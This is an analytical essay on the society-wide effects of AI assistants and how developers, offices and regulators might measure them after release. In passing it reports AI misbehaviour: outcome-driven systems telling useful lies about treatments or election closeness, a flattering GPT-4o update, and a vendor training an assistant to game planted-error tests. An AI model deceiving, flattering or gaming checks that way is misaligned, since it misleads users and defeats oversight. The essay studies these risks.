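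A company that tries to control the total effect must also decide what the total should be. Suppose the 500,000 people changed their votes because the assistant corrected a false claim about taxes. The shift would be the same size, but the company could reverse it only by keeping a true fact from voters, and it would then be steering the referendum. Kazeev and Phan describe a related danger. A system that aims only at good outcomes will find some lies useful, such as exaggerating how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it. Similarly, an assistant with the goal of raising turnout would have a reason to tell voters the race was closer than it was.

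Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), put more trust in the institutions that stand between a model and its effects. They point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or phishing, so most of the protection has to come later, for example from email filters. In a referendum, likewise, rival campaigns, journalists and the electoral authority can all respond to a misleading argument. Großmann agrees that institutions mediate the effects of AI, but replies that they also adapt to it, which can create new risks. For example, journalists who research their articles with the same assistant would be less likely to notice its slant.

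These are strong reasons not to give an assistant a preferred result. They are much weaker reasons for a developer not to check how its assistant leans, since checking requires no view on who should win. The developer could ask the assistant about the proposal 10,000 times and count the arguments for each side. It could then reword the proposal so that Yes and No swap places and see whether the lean follows the wording or the substance. If it follows the substance, the developer has to decide whether the evidence justifies it, because giving a bad argument as much space as a good one is also a distortion. The developer can publish the rule it used to decide and let both campaigns contest it.

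### When acceptable parts make a harmful whole

Großmann objects to per-interaction alignment because alignment "does not compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems may not be aligned as a group, and even an aligned group may harm the society around it. One of his examples is that many institutions can cope with the public only because writing to them takes time. He cites Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2026), who argue that individually safe AI systems can undermine institutions when many people use them.

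Suppose a planning office usually gets 200 comments on a building project and spends 15 minutes on each, for a total of 50 hours. If residents start using AI assistants and 20,000 of them send comments, the office would need 5,000 hours. Every comment may be sincere and lawful, and each resident was entitled to help with writing it. But the office can't read them all, so a resident who has found a real mistake in the plans may be worse off than before. Employers had a similar problem when they could no longer learn much from application letters.

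De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied a different way for groups to go wrong. They simulated groups of AI agents that all ran on the same language model and could each support one of two opinions. The researchers repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it what all the others supported and asked it to choose. Let *m* be the first opinion's lead, which runs from −1 (nobody supports it) to 1 (everybody does). The chance that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed the formula

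½ × (1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, *h* is the model's own preference and *β* is the strength of its tendency to follow the majority.

A group can get stuck on an opinion that its agents would tend to reject if they were evenly divided. With *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group of 50 chooses the first opinion about 60% of the time, so the group moves towards it. But if 45 agents start on the other side, *m* is −0.8 and the chance drops to about 6%. The group then stays on that side, with about 48 agents supporting it. If *h* is 0.4, the preference is strong enough to bring the group back to the first opinion.

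De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. The conditions for getting stuck held for more than 60% of the pairs with Google's Gemma 3 27B, and for about 30% with ChatGPT. On other subjects, groups always recovered. For example, Gemma agents returned to preferring renewable energy to fossil fuels however they started. The researchers also describe how a few hostile agents could tip a group permanently, but their illustrated example used many more than a few, adding 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50.

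The paper concludes that individual alignment "provides no guarantee of collective safety". Its simulations support this only in a narrow sense, because an "aligned" agent in them is one that follows its model's default opinion, whether or not that opinion is good. The agents also had no memory and saw one another's positions but no arguments. The 100 million voters talk to their assistant separately, so this mechanism wouldn't affect them. It matters more where many people's agents post on the same forum or negotiate with one another.

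Großmann also describes a comparison closer to ordinary work, in which Shen and colleagues (2026) built multi-agent organisations from models trained to follow Claude's constitution. These organisations met business goals better than single agents did, but their solutions followed the constitution's ethical principles less well. As Großmann notes, none of these experiments established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The experiments therefore can't show that faultless parts produce a harmful whole. The planning office example illustrates that point more clearly, although it is hypothetical, because the harm in it doesn't depend on a flaw in the assistants.

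### Writing and opinions that become more alike

Loss of variety is the clearest effect that is visible only across many texts, because a reader can't tell from one text whether other people are writing the same thing. Suppose 1,000 students each ask an assistant for an essay topic. The assistant has 50 good topics, and a preference model scores one of them 8.0 and the others 7.8. If training rewards each reply separately, all 1,000 students will get the same topic. Choosing at random would give each topic to about 20 students and lower the average score by less than 0.2. But a comparison of two replies would never favour the random choice, because the benefit of variety depends on what the other students receive.

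Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found a similar conflict between individual and collective results in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). They had 293 people write very short stories, some of them with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, and the least creative writers gained most. But those stories were also more similar to one another than the stories written without AI ideas.

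Training on human feedback may be part of the cause. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Vishakh Padmakumar and He He compared essays that people wrote alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. The similarity came mainly from the text the model contributed, while the sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

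In more recent work on peer review, Gusev found that reviewers of the same paper increasingly raised the same problems, though AI may not be the only reason. An author could not have noticed this trend from a single review.

The evidence on opinions is weaker. In the autocomplete experiments, people moved towards the assistant's position, so one popular assistant with a consistent lean could make its users' views more alike. A sycophantic assistant could instead drive their views further apart. Even a balanced assistant might narrow a debate, because if it gives all 100 million voters the same three arguments for each side, fewer of them will think of a fourth.

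Uniformity is sometimes welcome, as with standardised English spelling. Losing variety matters most where people rely on one another to notice different things, as they do on a review panel or in a public debate. A developer could preserve some variety by having its assistant vary which good answers it gives, but some users would then get their second-best answer for the benefit of the rest. That choice concerns society as a whole, so nobody can make it within a single conversation.

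### Who can see and change what

Großmann argues that handing a task to AI shouldn't erase human responsibility, and that those who deploy AI agents or supply them with resources should remain identifiable and accountable. It is reasonable to hold people responsible for what they can find out and change, and how much they can find out and change differs a great deal between the parties.

| | Can observe | Can change |
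|---|---|---|
| Developers | Patterns across conversations, and how the model answers the same question thousands of times | Training, default behaviour and guidelines |
| Deploying organisations | Errors, complaints and workloads where they use the system | Which tasks they give it, what instructions it gets and who checks the results |
| Users | Their own conversations and habits | What they ask, what they believe and where else they look |
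| Governments | Effects on public services, employment and elections, and whatever companies have to report | Rules for all companies, and the procedures of their own offices |

In the referendum example, only the developer is well placed to discover the effect on votes. An experiment would need about 157,000 people in each of two groups to reliably detect a shift of half a percentage point. Most universities and newspapers couldn't run one that large, but a company with 100 million users easily could. Such a company might rightly hesitate to experiment on voters. Checking whether the answers favor one side is much cheaper and involves no voters, so a developer that never checked could not use ignorance as an excuse.

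When a developer couldn't have anticipated an effect, it is fairer to judge how the developer acts after learning of it. For example, it would be harsh to blame a company the first time its users swamp a planning office with comments, but not the fiftieth time.

Users have the best claim to Sinnott-Armstrong's defence. A voter who asks one question can't know what the assistant has said to everyone else, and if she stopped using it, almost nothing would change. An organisation that deploys the assistant bears more responsibility. If a newspaper builds a referendum guide on an assistant and switches off its balanced answers, the newspaper is responsible for the resulting bias, even though the developer allowed the change.

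Governments can do things that no company can. The planning office could limit the length of comments, group similar ones together or hold a hearing, and a legislature could impose monitoring duties on every developer at once. But a government often wants a particular result in a referendum, so it would be a poor judge of whether an assistant's answers were balanced. An independent electoral authority would be a better judge, provided the developer gave it the means to test the assistant before the vote.

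Dividing responsibility in this way can leave gaps between the parties. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from earlier technological disasters, argues that safety depends on the whole sociotechnical system, as Selbst and colleagues argued about fairness. It criticises audits and documentation that focus on the model and haven't been shown to make outcomes safer. At the planning office, the developer could show that the comments were well written and the office could show that it had received them all, even though nobody had noticed the mistake in the plans.

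*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests a more useful check. It argues that hospitals, airlines and other safety-critical organisations stay safe by maintaining processes for reporting, contesting and learning from mistakes. It says safety reviews should check whether an AI system strengthens or weakens these processes. For the planning office, a reviewer could submit a comment that points out a real error and see whether any official acts on it.

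## Checking a system again after release

Planting errors in an office's work shows how the office performs on the day of the test. To find out whether an AI system has changed the office, someone has to run the test before the system arrives and repeat it later. Suppose a benefits office is about to adopt an assistant that drafts decisions on claims for caseworkers to approve or correct. Before the assistant arrives, the manager slips faulty drafts into the caseworkers' files, and they catch 80% of the errors. A year later, the assistant still passes every test it passed at release, but the caseworkers catch only 65% of the planted errors.

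The 80% is the baseline, and the manager has to measure it in advance because nobody can work out afterwards how carefully staff used to read. She also needs a comparison group, such as similar offices without the assistant, since a growing backlog could also make staff careless. She has to measure the staff and the office as well as the model, for example how many errors caseworkers catch, what they consider a good decision and how many claimants appeal. She should set a trigger beforehand, such as an inquiry if the catch rate drops below 70%, because it is easy to explain away a bad figure after seeing it. Someone must also have the power to act on the result by switching off the drafts or reducing caseloads without asking the vendor. The pilot studies that Selbst and colleagues recommended could supply some of these measurements, if somebody keeps and repeats them. The figures can't determine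 whether to judge by the old or the new idea of a good decision.

Many organisations seem to lack these preparations. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. Workshop participants asked whether anyone had established baselines, and called for thresholds that would trigger a review. One asked how to document "interpretive drift", in which users change their behaviour because they use a system. The workshops show what practitioners find difficult, but not how common each gap is. The report covers only AI systems and the components that interact with them directly, and leaves out wider social and economic indicators. That scope would include the caseworker who uses the system, but perhaps not the claimants who give up on appealing.

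### What tests of the model leave out

A developer might hope to skip most of this by running the release tests again. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that such tests can't support claims about a deployed system. They write the system's behaviour as

*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*),

where *M* is the model, *S* is what the product adds to it (instructions, memory, tools and screen design), and *C* is the context, including the users, their tasks and whoever oversees them. Suppose two hospitals use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model, while the other makes it ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies first. The two systems behave differently, and a test of the model alone can't tell them apart.

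To see what existing tests measure, two outside coders scored 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) on eight points. These were whether a benchmark measures how well a system

- clarifies vague requests,
- lets users steer how it works,
- helps them check its output,
- remembers earlier turns,
- maintains a shared understanding,
- shares the work of correcting mistakes,
- adapts to the individual user, and
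- operates under realistic workflows and oversight.

Each benchmark scored 0, 1 or 2 on each point. All 16 scored 0 for helping users check the output, and only one scored above 0 for letting them steer.

Vishwarupe and colleagues then tested whether the product's instructions make a difference. They gave three models the same medical, legal and technical questions under four sets of instructions. Coders rated the 180 transcripts without knowing which set was in use. The table shows average scores, out of 2, for helping the user check answers to vague questions. Each average comes from 12 transcripts.

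| Model | Plain instructions | Instructions to help users check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.50 |

The same instructions greatly changed one model's answers and made no measurable difference to another's, so a developer can't assume that a safeguard will still work after a change of model. The evidence is also limited because the study had no human participants and no live deployment, so nobody tried to check anything. The scores record only whether an answer stated its assumptions or suggested ways to verify it. The coders rated only three of the eight points in this experiment. Three of the eight also rest on earlier work by the same researchers, and The Ripple Effect Trap acknowledges that a different rubric would produce a different audit. Even the row of zeros depended on a rule for settling disagreements, since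 one coder had given a benchmark partial credit for its explanation metrics.

The experiment varied *S*, which the developer writes, but the ripple effect trap concerns *C*. In the benefits office, *M* and *S* stay the same all year, but the system's behavior leads the caseworkers to stop reading closely. To describe this, the formula would need a second line in which next year's *C* depends on this year's *B*. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) describes how this might happen with an agent that books travel. After several good trips, a user may check only the summary instead of the full itinerary, and then let the agent book any flight under $400 without asking. The paper calls for evaluations that follow such habits over time, but it offers no data to support its argument.

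Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that clicks, retention and completed tasks show whether a system meets the company's goals. A caseworker who approves every draft without reading it would improve all three, so companies that say they already monitor their products in use could miss the problem if they rely on these measures.

### Asking users a second time

Ratings have a similar weakness if users give them before acting on the advice. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension called BITE that also collects a later opinion. After a user talks to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about one of nine subjects, such as travel or job applications, BITE asks her to rate the conversation, then looks for a related email in her Gmail account. If she asked for hotel recommendations, for example, a booking confirmation might prompt BITE to show her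 the old conversation and ask whether she would still rate it the same way.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated their trust a second time for 71 of them, on average 44 hours after the first rating. Trust fell in 32 of the 71 and rose in 8. A thumbs-up button would have recorded only the initial confidence of one participant, who told colleagues about a workplace policy based on what ChatGPT had said, until one of them explained that the policy was no longer in force.

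The study shows that the method can work, but very little about users in general. Trust was the only one of five ratings with a statistically significant change (p = 0.045). If five independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

One disappointed person can lower many of the ratings, so the 71 pairs are also not 71 separate pieces of evidence. Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't state whether their test counted conversations or people, but it probably used an average for each person. All 29 changes in the clarity rating were downward, which would almost never happen by chance if the ratings were independent, so a test that counted conversations should have given a p-value far below the reported 0.068. Averaging by person would be the right approach, but the finding on trust would then rest on at most eight averages.

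More than two-thirds of the conversations concerned homework, and the participants were mostly students who used AI often. The researchers did not ask a comparison group again without a related email, so some ratings might have fallen anyway. BITE may also have changed its users. One participant said the repeated questions had made her notice how readily the model agreed with her, and she began to take its praise less seriously.

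A lower rating doesn't mean that anyone's values changed, either. The person who discovered that the policy was out of date had learned a fact and still wanted accurate answers. What people want from an assistant probably takes longer than two days to change, and a researcher would need to follow many more people to detect such a change.

### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a year with its assistant makes people less inclined to rely on their own judgement. It measures this on a scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25, and compares users with an equally large group of non-users. The number of people it needs in each group is

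*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*²/*d*²,

where *σ* is the standard deviation and *d* is the smallest difference it wants to detect. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that the test will report a difference in only 5% of cases where none exists. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test will detect a real difference of size *d* four times out of five.

| Difference to detect | People in each group |
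|---|---|
| 10 points | about 100 |
| 5 points | about 390 |
| 1 point | about 9,800 |
| 0.5 points | about 39,200 |

An average shift of one point can matter, because it could consist of one user in 25 moving by 25 points while the others stay the same. A developer with millions of users can easily survey the 9,800 needed in each group. If people's scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the baseline score cuts each group to about 5,000.

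Non-users are harder to find. Even if the developer surveyed an unlimited number of users, it would need about 4,900 people without the assistant to detect a one-point difference. If half the supposed non-users have the assistant on their phones, the measured difference shrinks to half a point and each group has to be four times as large. If nine in ten have it, the difference shrinks to 0.1 points and each group needs about 980,000 people.

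The few people who still avoid a popular product are also likely to differ from everyone else, since they may distrust technology or have jobs in which it is useless. A baseline helps with differences that were there from the start, but not with changes that reach people who never open the product. Suppose that users' average score falls from 60 to 54 in a year and non-users' from 60 to 58. If something unrelated to the assistant lowered both groups' scores by 2 points, the assistant lowered users' scores by 4. But if non-users rely less on their own judgement because their colleagues now expect AI-written plans, the assistant lowered users' scores by 6 points and non-users' by 2. The survey results would be the same in both cases. Job applicants on Freelancer.com who wrote their own letters similarly lost out because of other people's use of AI.

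### Releasing a product in stages

A developer can create a comparison group by releasing the product in stages. For example, it could recruit firms that want the assistant and choose half of them at random to receive it in January, while the others wait a year. The two groups resemble each other because they were chosen at random. If everyone in a firm starts together, the developer can also see changes in meetings, promotions and standards of work that it would miss if it gave the assistant to randomly chosen individuals.

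Choosing whole firms makes the study larger, because people who work together tend to resemble one another. The usual correction multiplies the number of people by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*,

where *m* is the number surveyed in each firm and *r* is the share of the variation that lies between firms. With 50 people per firm and *r* at 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45. Detecting a one-point shift would then take about 34,000 people in each group, or roughly 680 firms. Few companies could organise that, although a shift of five points would need only about 27 firms in each group.

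The comparison lasts only until the waiting group gets the product. Kentucky's judges gradually returned to their old habits over several years, so a one-year delay would have ended partway through that change. A developer could hold back a small group for longer, but this becomes harder to justify as the product becomes more useful, and people in the group may subscribe to a rival's assistant. The developer also has to stage the release at the level where the harm would occur. If half of the applicants for the same jobs receive a writing tool, the study will show that the tool helps them but miss the damage to the hiring system that both halves share. To detect that damage, the developer would have to release the tool in some job markets and not in others.

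Staged release is therefore a partial solution, and it works only if someone plans what to measure. OpenAI first gave the flattering GPT-4o update to a small number of users, but mainly learned that they liked it.

### What the law requires and developers promise

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to monitor them after release. Providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance and use the findings in their risk management, according to Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production*. But in July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed most of the high-risk rules. They will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products already subject to EU safety rules from 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

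It is less clear whether the monitoring duty already applies. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists it as applying to some of the systems built into products since 2 August 2026. Both accounts could be right if the amendment delayed the requirements but not the duty to monitor compliance with them. Even so, a provider would have little to monitor until the requirements apply.

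This duty mainly concerns faults in the system. The one reason to extend it to changes in people is that the Act also requires that human overseers can do their job and stay alert to the danger of relying on the system too much. A provider could take that as a reason to measure whether caseworkers still catch errors. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring after release, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), and could make that reading explicit. However, an assistant that writes letters for applicants would not normally count as high-risk, so the law would require monitoring of employers' screening software but not of the writing tool that made the letters less informative.

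The Act's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk reach further in principle. They apply to the most capable models, and the definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on society as a whole. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from use, and report serious incidents. A company could treat widespread dependence on its assistant as such a risk. But the Act doesn't prescribe a baseline or a comparison group, and incident reports are a poor way to find gradual changes. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who ask how a reporting system could record a harm that affects thousands of people but may be invisible in any one of them.

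Developers' monitoring comes closest to measuring changes in users. Anthropic looked for signs of disempowerment in Claude conversations, and OpenAI estimated how many users showed emotional attachment to ChatGPT. This monitoring is voluntary and covers what people type, not what happens to them or their workplaces afterwards. Clio's developers, whose tool was used in the Claude study, caution that it can't show a user's intentions with certainty or reveal the full effects on society. After withdrawing an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, OpenAI promised more tests before release, but those tests would not show how users change later.

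In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Embedded evaluators could examine usage records that companies don't share with outsiders. What the companies ask and allow them to do will determine whether they look for changes in users or only for dangerous behaviour by models. The company will still decide whether to act on what they find, unless the evaluators can also delay or withdraw a product.

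### Privacy, cost and attribution

To learn how an assistant has changed someone, a researcher may need to know what that person asked it, what they did next and how they felt about it a year later. Few people would want a company to keep such a record. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off between privacy and detail, and note that the law may forbid companies to share activity logs without consent. BITE reduces the problem by storing browsing records on the user's own computer and asking permission to share only the period between a conversation and the related email. Three of the eight participants still wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses. People who refuse may also differ from those who agree, so stronger privacy can make the results less representative, though this is acceptable for most purposes. Researchers could answer many of the questions about institutions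 with anonymous surveys and tests containing planted errors, without reading private conversations.

Cost is less of an obstacle for large developers than for their customers. If each participant receives $20 for two surveys, a study with 9,800 people in each group costs about $390,000 in payments. A benefits office couldn't afford that, but it doesn't need to detect a one-point shift. To distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 70%, it would need about 290 planted errors in each group, or somewhat more because each caseworker handles several. Staff time and delay may be bigger obstacles than the payments. One workshop participant complained that months can pass before an organisation approves even a low-risk field study, by which time the product may have changed.

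The most serious difficulty is establishing that the system caused a change. During the year between two measurements, the developer may replace the model, a rival may launch a better one, and the office may lose a quarter of its staff. Many people also use several assistants, and no survey can show how much each one changed their habits. Random assignment solves much of this problem at the beginning, but once nearly everyone uses AI, researchers have to rely on weaker comparisons.

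How certain the cause must be depends on how the result will be used. If caseworkers miss more errors than they used to, claimants are worse off whatever the cause, so the manager should respond before the cause is known. She needs to know the cause before she removes the assistant, because removing it won't help if the real problem is the backlog. A regulator who wants to fine the vendor needs even stronger evidence. An inquiry can therefore begin on much weaker evidence than is needed to assign blame.

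### When people know what is measured

Publishing a measure can also provoke reactivity. Participants in workshops described by Rao and colleagues raised Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people use it for control. If the benefits office publishes its catch rate and ties bonuses to it, caseworkers will learn what the planted errors look like. They may get very good at spotting wrong dates and pay less attention to unfair decisions. The vendor could also train the assistant to flag the same kinds of error. The catch rate would rise, much as American law schools raised their rankings, but claimants would get worse decisions.

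Workshop participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are easy to find. An office can count caught errors more easily than it can tell whether staff still think claimants deserve a careful reading. If only the error count triggers an inquiry, managers may come to treat it as the only measure of good work, and the monitoring would then cause the kind of value shift it was meant to detect.

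Keeping the measure secret would prevent some of the gaming, but people can't contest a measure they don't know about, and outsiders can't tell whether the office chose a flattering one. A reasonable compromise is to publish the general method, the trigger and the results, and keep the individual test items secret until they have been used. An outside body could write new items each year, and the office could keep the results out of decisions about individual pay and promotion.

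Some reactivity is welcome. Airport screeners look more carefully at X-ray images because they know the machine sometimes inserts a fake image of a weapon, and caseworkers who expect planted errors may read every draft more closely. The tests would then protect claimants directly, but they would no longer show how carefully staff read when nobody is testing them. If an office saw good results and cancelled the programme, its staff could become less careful.
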